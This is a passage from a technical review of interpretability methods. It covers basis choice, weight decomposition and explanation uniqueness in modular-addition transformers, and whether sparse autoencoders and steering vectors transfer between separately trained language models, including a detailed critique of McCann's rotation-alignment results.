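Allowing only rotations may be too strict, however, for networks without normalisation. Suppose a network stores two variables u and v on separate axes, as the activation (u, v). Another network could behave identically but store (u + v, v) and recover u by subtracting. No rotation separates the variables in this second network. Replacing its first coordinate to change u also brings in v from the source, so distributed alignment search would fail, though it would succeed on the first network. Weight decay makes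 the second version less likely because its squared weights sum to 6 rather than 4. Allowing every invertible linear map would remove the problem but give the search more freedom to fit.

### Choosing the axes

A successful search identifies a subspace but does not determine the axes within it. An MLP's hidden neurons have a privileged basis, but the architecture does not provide one for the residual stream, so researchers have looked for other criteria for choosing axes there.

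Sparsity is the most popular criterion for choosing a basis. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, on the assumption that only a few features are present at a time. Modular addition fits this assumption badly because the waves are active on nearly every input, and describing one point on a circle takes both a cosine and a sine. A dictionary with a separate direction for each of the 113 answers would need only one entry per input. Judged by sparsity alone, that dictionary is the better description, although it hides the circles and makes the network look like a lookup table.

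Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, proposed a criterion based on what the next layer uses. Working backwards from the output, their method does the following at each layer:

1. It finds the principal components of the activations, drops directions with almost no variation, and rescales the others to have equal variance.
2. It measures how strongly each feature already found in the next layer responds to a small change in each direction.
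3. It rotates the axes to line up with the strongest responses, using a singular value decomposition, and drops directions to which the next layer does not respond.
4. It scales each remaining direction by its importance for the next layer.

The rescaling in step 1 removes any stretch in the original coordinates, and step 3 removes the remaining rotation. Networks that differ only by an invertible change of basis should therefore end up with the same axes, as long as no two directions are equally important. Like Schiffman's core extraction, the method combines how much the representation varies along a direction with how much that direction affects later computation.

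Bushnaq and colleagues tested the local interaction basis on five transformers trained on addition modulo 113, using principal components as the baseline. It was better at discarding useless directions, leaving 3 irrelevant features in the middle layer across the five seeds, compared with about 14 for principal components. Connections through the attention layer were also sparser in all five networks, meaning the team could delete more of them while keeping accuracy above 99.9 per cent. Connections through the MLP were sparser in only three.

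The new basis was not consistently better than principal components at finding the waves. The team counted how many of the ten leading features in each layer were at least 90 per cent a single wave. The two methods tied in three seeds, principal components had more such features in a fourth (16 to 14), and the new basis had more in the fifth (13 to 5). On the small language model GPT-2, the new basis's features were no easier to interpret than principal components.

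Symmetry may explain the tie. The points on a circle vary equally in every direction of its plane, so neither variation nor importance can single out one pair of axes. If two circles are equally strong, these measures also cannot distinguish an axis that lies in one circle's plane from an axis that mixes both. Adding 1 does separate the circles, because it turns the plane of each key frequency by a different angle. Only one division of the space into planes is compatible with this movement. Within each plane, the choice of axes is still arbitrary, and the first axis could go through the point for 0 or the point for 5.

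### Decomposing the weights instead

Activations show what a network represents on given inputs, but the weights contain the operations, so some researchers split up the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes all the weights of a network as a sum of components of the same shape. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the components must add up to the original network, each should be simple, and only a few should matter for any one input. The method estimates how much each component contributes to the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

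In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced this ranking with a learned estimate of which components are necessary for each input, and used rank-one components. They report that their version is less sensitive to its settings, works on somewhat larger models and recovers known mechanisms in toy models more accurately.

An advantage of these criteria is that the choice of coordinates for the residual stream does not affect which decomposition meets them best. If we rotate the residual stream, every component rotates with the weights. The rotated components still add up to the rotated network, have the same rank and matter for the same inputs.

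Many different sets of components, however, can sum to the same weight matrix. The 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of a part that copies the horizontal coordinate and a part that copies the vertical one, but we can split it equally well along any other two perpendicular axes. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that the weights alone do not show which components the model actually uses, and proposes decomposing activations and weights together, so that each component has to read or write recognisable activation features.

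Modular addition would be a hard test for all of these methods. A network with five key frequencies uses all five circles for every pair of numbers, so requiring that only a few components matter for each input does not help separate one circle from another. That requirement is better suited to networks that use different mechanisms for different inputs.

### Which differences matter?

One reply is that an explanation does not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation need only predict what a network will do and how it will respond to changes. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Schiffman similarly recommends studying what equivalent networks have in common and ignoring the rest. On this view, an explanation should be unique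 only up to differences that don't affect predictions or interventions.

The standard is reasonable, and stricter than it sounds. The three readings of the made-up XOR network agreed on every input, where we count an output above one half as 1. Now suppose we run the network on 00 but take the activation of the first neuron, which computes 2a + b, from a run on 01. That activation rises from 0 to 1. Under the reading "OR with AND", this is a change from false to true, so the output should become 1, but it is one third, which counts as 0. The reversed reading fails in the same way when we swap the other neuron. "Copies of a and b" fails when we run the network on 01 and take the first neuron's activation from 10. These swaps rule out all three readings but not the plain description that the network adds 2a + b to a + 2b.

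Applied to modular addition, the standard sorts the open questions into those that evidence can settle and those that it cannot.

| Difference between two descriptions | What could tell them apart |
|---|---|
| Axes within the plane of one circle | nothing |
| Rotation of the whole residual stream | nothing, if the interventions rotate too |
| Stretch of the residual stream, without normalisation | only interventions that depend on right angles, such as removing a perpendicular part |
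| Different key frequencies | the probabilities of wrong answers, or removing one frequency |
| Clock or Pizza scores | which pairs fail when only one circle is left |

The third row shows why we need to state which interventions are permitted. The same ablation can damage one stretched copy more than another. If we count that as a real difference, the explanation depends on coordinates that we can't determine from the network's behaviour. If we don't, we have to define ablations so that stretching doesn't change their effect, for example by specifying both the directions to remove and the directions to keep.

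The pragmatic standard is also less useful for predicting behaviour outside the tested range. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations that were equivalent under the tests they ran, but many of them would presumably differ under other tests. Until someone runs those tests, the claim that no intervention distinguishes the explanations can cover only the interventions tried so far.

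## Do interpretability tools carry over between separately trained models?

If separately trained networks are rotated copies of each other, an analyst who finds a meaningful direction in one should be able to transfer it to another with a fitted rotation instead of starting again. Researchers have tested this mainly on language models, outside the study of grokking, and mostly with sparse autoencoders and steering vectors.

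### Why the tools depend on coordinates

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a list of feature values,

f = max(0, xW_e + b_e),

and the decoder turns these back into an approximate activation, fW_d + b_d. Each column of W_e is a direction that the encoder checks for one feature, and the matching row of W_d is the direction that the decoder writes when the feature is active. Training makes the reconstruction accurate while keeping most features at zero, either by penalising their total or by keeping only the largest few. The rows of W_d are the autoencoder's dictionary.

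To make a steering vector, researchers average a layer's activations over texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, and subtract the average over texts without it. Adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream should push the model's output towards that property.

An encoder direction and a steering vector are both lists of numbers in one network's coordinates. Suppose a feature lies along the first of two axes, so the encoder's direction is (1, 0) and an activation of (3, 0) gives the feature a value of 3. In a copy of the network rotated by 90 degrees, the same input produces (0, 3), and the old encoder gives the feature a value of 0. A steering vector of (2, 0), which strengthened the feature in the original network, now changes a coordinate unrelated to it.

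If we know the rotation Q, we can convert both the autoencoder and the steering vector exactly. The encoder W_e becomes QᵀW_e, the dictionary W_d becomes W_dQ, the decoder's bias b_d becomes b_dQ, and the steering vector v becomes vQ. The encoder's bias stays the same. For separately trained networks, we have to estimate Q, usually with Procrustes alignment, so the accuracy of the conversion depends on how well the estimated rotation fits.

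### One fitted rotation at each layer

McCann applied this idea to two sets of transformers. The first set contains two-layer networks of width 64 with 104,448 weights. They take a sequence of three kinds of bracket and output, at each position, the current bracket, how many brackets are still open and whether the sequence has been valid so far. Five of them share frozen input and output matrices, and another five share nothing. The second set is nine public copies of Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model of width 512, each trained from a different seed.

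For each set, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one network and used it to reconstruct the activations of the others. The score is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the activations' variance. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always giving the average activation scores 0. A reconstruction that varies as much as the activations but is uncorrelated with them scores about −1, because the squared error is then roughly the sum of the two variances.

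The table gives the ranges across layers. It includes only the bracket networks with shared input and output matrices, and the autoencoders have eight times as many features as the stream has coordinates.

| Measurement | Bracket networks | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without alignment | below 0 at every internal site | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after a fitted rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
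| Explained variance on matched random noise | 0.94 to 0.98 | not reported |
| Average feature correlation without alignment | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Average feature correlation after a fitted rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

On Pythia, the unaligned scores were negative from the output of the third layer onward. The rotation therefore makes a large difference, and finding it takes only one batch of activations and one singular value decomposition.

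The coordinates also change during a single training run. An autoencoder trained on activations from the middle layer of one Pythia network at step 3,000 scored 0.907 on those activations. On the same network at step 143,000, it scored −0.86, and 0.73 after a rotation. This result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, but it suggests that an analyst may need a new rotation even for a later version of the same model.

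### Good reconstruction without shared features

The third row of the table weakens the natural reading of the second. McCann fed the bracket network's autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The autoencoder still explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance, even though the noise contained no information about brackets. With 512 dictionary directions in a 64-dimensional space, it can reconstruct almost any cloud of points shaped roughly like the real activations.

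The reconstruction score cannot show that two networks have the same features. It compares each rotated activation with its own reconstruction, so shuffling which activation belongs to which input would not change the score. The fitted rotation does depend on matching inputs, and it would not align the two sets of activations if the networks' responses were unrelated. The high score is therefore evidence that the two sets have broadly similar shapes, but much weaker evidence that the networks share particular features. The same caution probably applies to the earlier close fit for the bracket networks that share nothing, because McCann also describes it as a reconstruction score.

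Feature correlations are more informative. To measure them, McCann ran the same inputs through two networks, applied one autoencoder to both and checked whether each feature rose and fell on the same tokens. The best layer average on Pythia was 0.44, which means that one network's feature values account for only about 19 per cent of the variation in the other's. Depending on the layer, between 15 and 51 per cent of the features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation clearly helps, since the average was near zero before it was applied, but McCann's statement that it accounts for most of the difference between seeds does not fit these numbers.

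### A suspicious match between dictionaries

McCann also compared, without any rotation, the dictionaries of autoencoders trained separately on each network. At the intermediate layers, dictionary directions from one Pythia network had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 with their closest matches from another. For the bracket networks, the average was 0.89. McCann takes this to mean that the decoders agree even though the encoders work in rotated frames, and warns that researchers who compare only decoders will overestimate how well features transfer.

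Basic geometry makes that explanation hard to accept. If a random rotation separates two networks and each dictionary follows its own network's features, the dictionaries should differ by the same rotation. The cosine between two unrelated directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, and the largest of n such cosines averages at most √(2 ln n / d). This limit is 0.18 for 4,096 features in 512 dimensions and 0.44 for 512 features in 64 dimensions. The reported matches are far above both limits. McCann's paper does not include this calculation.

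One possible cause is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights. Two dictionaries that start with identical directions and change little during training will still match at the end, whatever the networks have learned. McCann does not say whether the autoencoders shared an initialisation. The Pythia autoencoders were trained on only 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 16 tokens per feature, so many directions may well have barely moved.

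In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect this is why another group could match features so well between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models.

The explanation is easy to test by repeating the experiment with different starting weights for each autoencoder. If the explanation is right, the unrotated match should fall to chance. If the networks also share features up to a rotation, applying the fitted rotation to one dictionary should restore the match. McCann reports neither measurement. The reconstruction results do not depend on the outcome of these tests, since they use a single autoencoder.

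### Are the rotations uniformly random?

McCann also claims that each fitted rotation R is a uniform random draw from all possible rotations. This is plausible after training with plain gradient descent, but less so after training with Adam, which can favour some axes.

Part of the evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix. Over 56 fitted rotations on Pythia it averaged 31.99, and the expected value for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is 32.00. But the squared distance is

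‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R,

so a value close to 32 only shows that the diagonal entries of R average about zero.

The rest of the evidence comes mainly from the eigenvalues of R, which all lie on the unit circle. Their angles were so evenly spread that they could not be distinguished by a statistical test from those of a uniformly random rotation. However, a matrix with no randomness can also have evenly spread angles. For example, the matrix that moves each of the 512 coordinates to the next place, and the last one to the first, has 512 equally spaced eigenvalues on the circle, and its distance from the identity is exactly 32.

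McCann checked for reorderings of the coordinates, and the nearest one was 29.6 away from R, so the fitted rotations are not simple shifts. But the eigenvalue test cannot establish randomness by itself, because eigenvalues stay the same under a change of basis. The cyclic shift written in another set of axes would look random by all three measures, even if the same matrix connected every pair of networks. This counterexample is not in McCann's paper. A better test would check where the rotations for different pairs send a few chosen directions.

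Procrustes alignment could also produce some of R's apparent randomness. It has to rotate all 512 dimensions, including those where the activations hardly vary and the data therefore barely constrain the rotation. R could then look random as a whole even if it followed a pattern in the few directions that matter.

Whether the same rotation works at every layer is a more useful question than whether R is random. A weight symmetry of the whole network requires a single rotation for the entire residual stream, but McCann fits a separate rotation at each of seven sites and does not report whether they agree. If the rotation fitted at one layer also worked at the others, that would be much stronger evidence that the networks are rotated copies of each other.

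### Steering vectors and weights

The steering experiments tested vectors without rotating them. In the bracket networks with shared input and output matrices, McCann built three vectors on one network and added them to the other four:

- A vector that shifts the reported depth worked almost equally well in the other networks.
- A vector that stops the network from reporting an invalid sequence needed about four times the dose.
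- A vector that strengthens the signal for closing brackets had no effect on the original network at a low dose, but lowered accuracy in the others by 0.183.

McCann attributes these differences to the frozen output matrices, which fix some directions for all five networks. The depth vector lies along one of these directions, but the closing-bracket vector mostly doesn't.

On Pythia, where the networks share no matrices, the three vectors concerned sentiment, a preference between names and the size of numbers. Each vector changed the other networks' output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the network it came from. McCann calls this inverted transfer and in places describes it as a change of sign, but the measurement is a KL divergence, which is never negative and doesn't record the direction of a change. A vector pointing in an arbitrary direction could disrupt a network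 badly without making its text more negative or positive in sentiment.

According to the abstract, steering vectors transfer between networks after a fitted rotation, but the paper reports no test of a rotated vector. Its experiments show that unrotated vectors often fail, which would be expected if the networks' coordinates differed by a rotation or in any other way.

McCann's attempt to align the weights failed. The search covered the order of heads and neurons, rotations within heads, the scaling of neurons and a rotation of the residual stream, but the worst-fitting matrix still had a mean squared error of 0.26 to 0.30, far above the threshold of 0.001 set in advance. McCann concludes that different weights can produce activations that match up to a rotation.

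That may be right, but the search was not good enough to prove it. McCann also tried to minimise a combination of weight error and activation error, and reports that every such run did worse on both than the search on weights alone. As long as both errors count positively, the weights-only solution must also have a lower combined error, so the optimiser missed a better solution that was already known. At the two highest settings, the printed formula gives weight error a negative sign, which rewards making it larger. The failure to predict the effect of removing components, described at the start, is better evidence that these networks are not simply copies of each other in different coordinates.

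### Different dictionaries for the same model

Two autoencoders can differ even when their coordinates are perfectly aligned. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's seed. The activations were identical, so there was no rotation between them.

One study paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another trained from a different seed. It chose the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. On an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of 32,768 features were shared. On Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of about 131,000 features were shared. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35 per cent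 of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings, so they were not just noise. Autoencoders that penalise the total feature activation, like McCann's, agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of features. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller autoencoders found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

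A mismatch between two networks' dictionaries therefore doesn't show that the networks differ. To compare networks, an analyst should convert one dictionary and apply it to both, instead of training two and hoping that they match.

The amount of training data matters more for features than for reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared them with references trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. But for one autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of the features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, rising to 29 per cent at 50 million. This supports the objection to McCann's reconstruction scores, because two autoencoders can preserve nearly the same information and still divide it into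 different features.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove when more data will make the dictionaries agree. Both training runs must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique up to the order of the features. More data can help only with the first condition. They cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change between seeds tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do not change. If so, the subspace may carry over even when the axes within it are arbitrary, as they are in the plane of one circle in modular addition.

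### Maps between models of different sizes

When two models have different widths, no rotation can map one residual stream onto the whole of the other. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) instead used affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a fixed vector. They fitted one map from the smaller model to the larger and another in the opposite direction, with a penalty if the two did not undo each other. The model pairs came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families, and both models in each pair had the same training data and vocabulary.

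One way to test a map between two models is to run the first layers of one model, map the resulting activation to the other model, and run that model's remaining layers. GPT-2 Small has a next-token loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 Medium has 2.77. Starting in Small and finishing in Medium gave 3.08, so the larger model's later layers brought no improvement. For the other two pairs of models, the combination was worse than the smaller model alone.

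An autoencoder transfers by composing the maps. If P↓ and b↓ take the larger model's activations down and P↑ and b↑ take the smaller model's activations up, the larger model's autoencoder has

- encoder P↓W_e, with bias b↓W_e + b_e;
- decoder W_dP↑, with bias b_dP↑ + b↑.

This reduces to the conversion given earlier when the two models have equal width and are related exactly by a rotation. The transferred autoencoders performed better than random ones but worse than those trained on the larger model. One reason is that they can use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has, which for the GPT-2 pair is 768 of the larger model's 1,024.

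Transferred autoencoders were more useful as a starting point for training. On the Pythia pair, training from the transferred autoencoder reached about 90 per cent explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training from scratch, counting the computation for the maps. For small dictionaries, the maps took more computation than they saved.

Chen and colleagues tested whether steering vectors still work when mapped between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They built vectors that make a model answer in another European language, then counted how many answers to 163 prompts were in the target language after the transfer. The vectors worked on average, but individual languages tended to transfer either almost perfectly or hardly at all. More common languages did better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

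Some features of the GPT-2 autoencoder also transferred better than others. Features tied to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly kept their effect on predictions. Features tied to meaning varied more, and some transferred poorly. A single fit score for the whole layer averages over these differences, so a good score is only weak evidence that any one feature transferred well.

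McCann says that the best map between networks of the same size is a rotation, not just any affine map, but doesn't compare the two. Fitting both on one batch of text and testing them on another would show how much requiring a rotation lowers accuracy. If the affine map did no better, that would be good evidence for a rotation.

### Finding the same computation again

Schiffman instead repeats the analysis in each language model and compares the results. The work covers six models from four families: GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. Their residual streams have between 768 and 5,120 coordinates.

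The first task is to choose a verb that agrees with its subject when a nearer noun differs in number, as in "The key to the cabinets". Schiffman defined the output as the scores of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was", and used core extraction to find the directions that affect it. In every model, one direction in a late layer dominated. The second-strongest direction had a squared singular value at most a fortieth as large.

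Schiffman measured performance by how often a plural prompt gets a higher plural score than a singular prompt, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The intact models scored 0.81 to 0.93. The table gives the range of scores across the six models after each intervention.

| Intervention on the agreement axis | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep only this axis | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Remove it | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| Reverse it | 0.02 to 0.09 |

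Removing the axis lowers performance to below chance, probably because the models then make the verb agree with the misleading noun. Reversing the axis during text generation produces errors such as "all men is created equal". These errors also occur with verbs that were not used to find the axis.

To compare models, Schiffman ran the same prompts through each and correlated the prompts' positions along the models' axes. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Some correlation is unavoidable, since any two axes that separate singular from plural will correlate on prompts of both kinds. But the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effect of both nouns' number, so the models are also somewhat similar in which prompts they place further toward singular or plural.

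This is good evidence that all six models represent number in a similar way. But Schiffman extracted the axis separately in each model, from that model's own activations and gradients, so the results don't show whether a fitted map would carry one model's axis to the right place in another. Comparing a single axis also leaves little to align except its sign and scale.

In the second task, which has more internal structure, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A core at the final token alone could reverse the answer, but removing it left the score at 0.80 or higher, so Schiffman extracted a second core at the repeated name. The smallest pair that the behaviour depended on had 16 to 143 dimensions in total, less than 5 per cent of each model's width. On new sentences and names, keeping only the two cores preserved the answers, reversing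 either one reversed them, and removing both lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.69.

Schiffman then fitted a matrix A that predicts the core at the final token from the core at the repeated name. To test A, Schiffman replaced the core's activation at the repeated name with one from a prompt in which the other name was repeated, and measured how well A predicted the change at the final token. Each model's own matrix explained 77 per cent of that change on average. A matrix from another model explained 60 per cent after linear maps matched the two models' cores, and about 0 per cent when the matching was shuffled.

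This is the most direct evidence here that part of a computation can carry over between model families. GPT-2 Small raises the average somewhat, because its core at the final token has only two dimensions and borrowed matrices explain 89 per cent of its response. In Schiffman's figures for the other five models, a borrowed matrix explains about 55 per cent of the response on average, compared with 76 per cent for the model's own matrix. The maps between the cores are general linear maps, so the result supports a shared linear structure but does not suggest that the models differ by a rotation.

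### What has to be refitted for each model

All of these methods require measurements on the new model. At a minimum, an analyst has to run the same texts through both models and choose which layers to match. The table lists what else each tool needs.

| Tool | What can carry over | What needs fitting or checking again |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | the dictionary, or a starting point for training | the map at each layer, and whether each feature still responds to the same inputs |
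| Steering vector | the direction, after mapping | the map, the dose, and whether the output changes in the intended way |
| Agreement axis | the prompts and the extraction method | the layer, the axis and its sign |
| Two-site circuit | much of the link between the sites | the layers, both cores and the maps that match them |
| Account of which components matter | a list of candidates | the damage from removing each component |

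A steering vector's strength must be measured again after it is mapped to another model, because the mapping can change its length and because models differ in how strongly they represent a property. Chen and colleagues rescaled each mapped vector to length 1, then calculated the steering strength from the new model's activations on the target language.

Labels also need checking, because a converted feature that responded to legal citations in one model may respond to something broader in another, even if the reconstruction score is good. Running both models on the same texts and correlating the feature's values, as McCann did, takes little compute and can identify the features that still respond to the same thing.

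An analyst can predict some transfer failures between two grokked transformers by comparing the key frequencies of their embeddings, before fitting any map between them. A direction for a frequency that only one network uses cannot transfer to the other. Language models have no comparable list of frequencies, so the analyst has to test features one at a time to find out which are missing from the other model.
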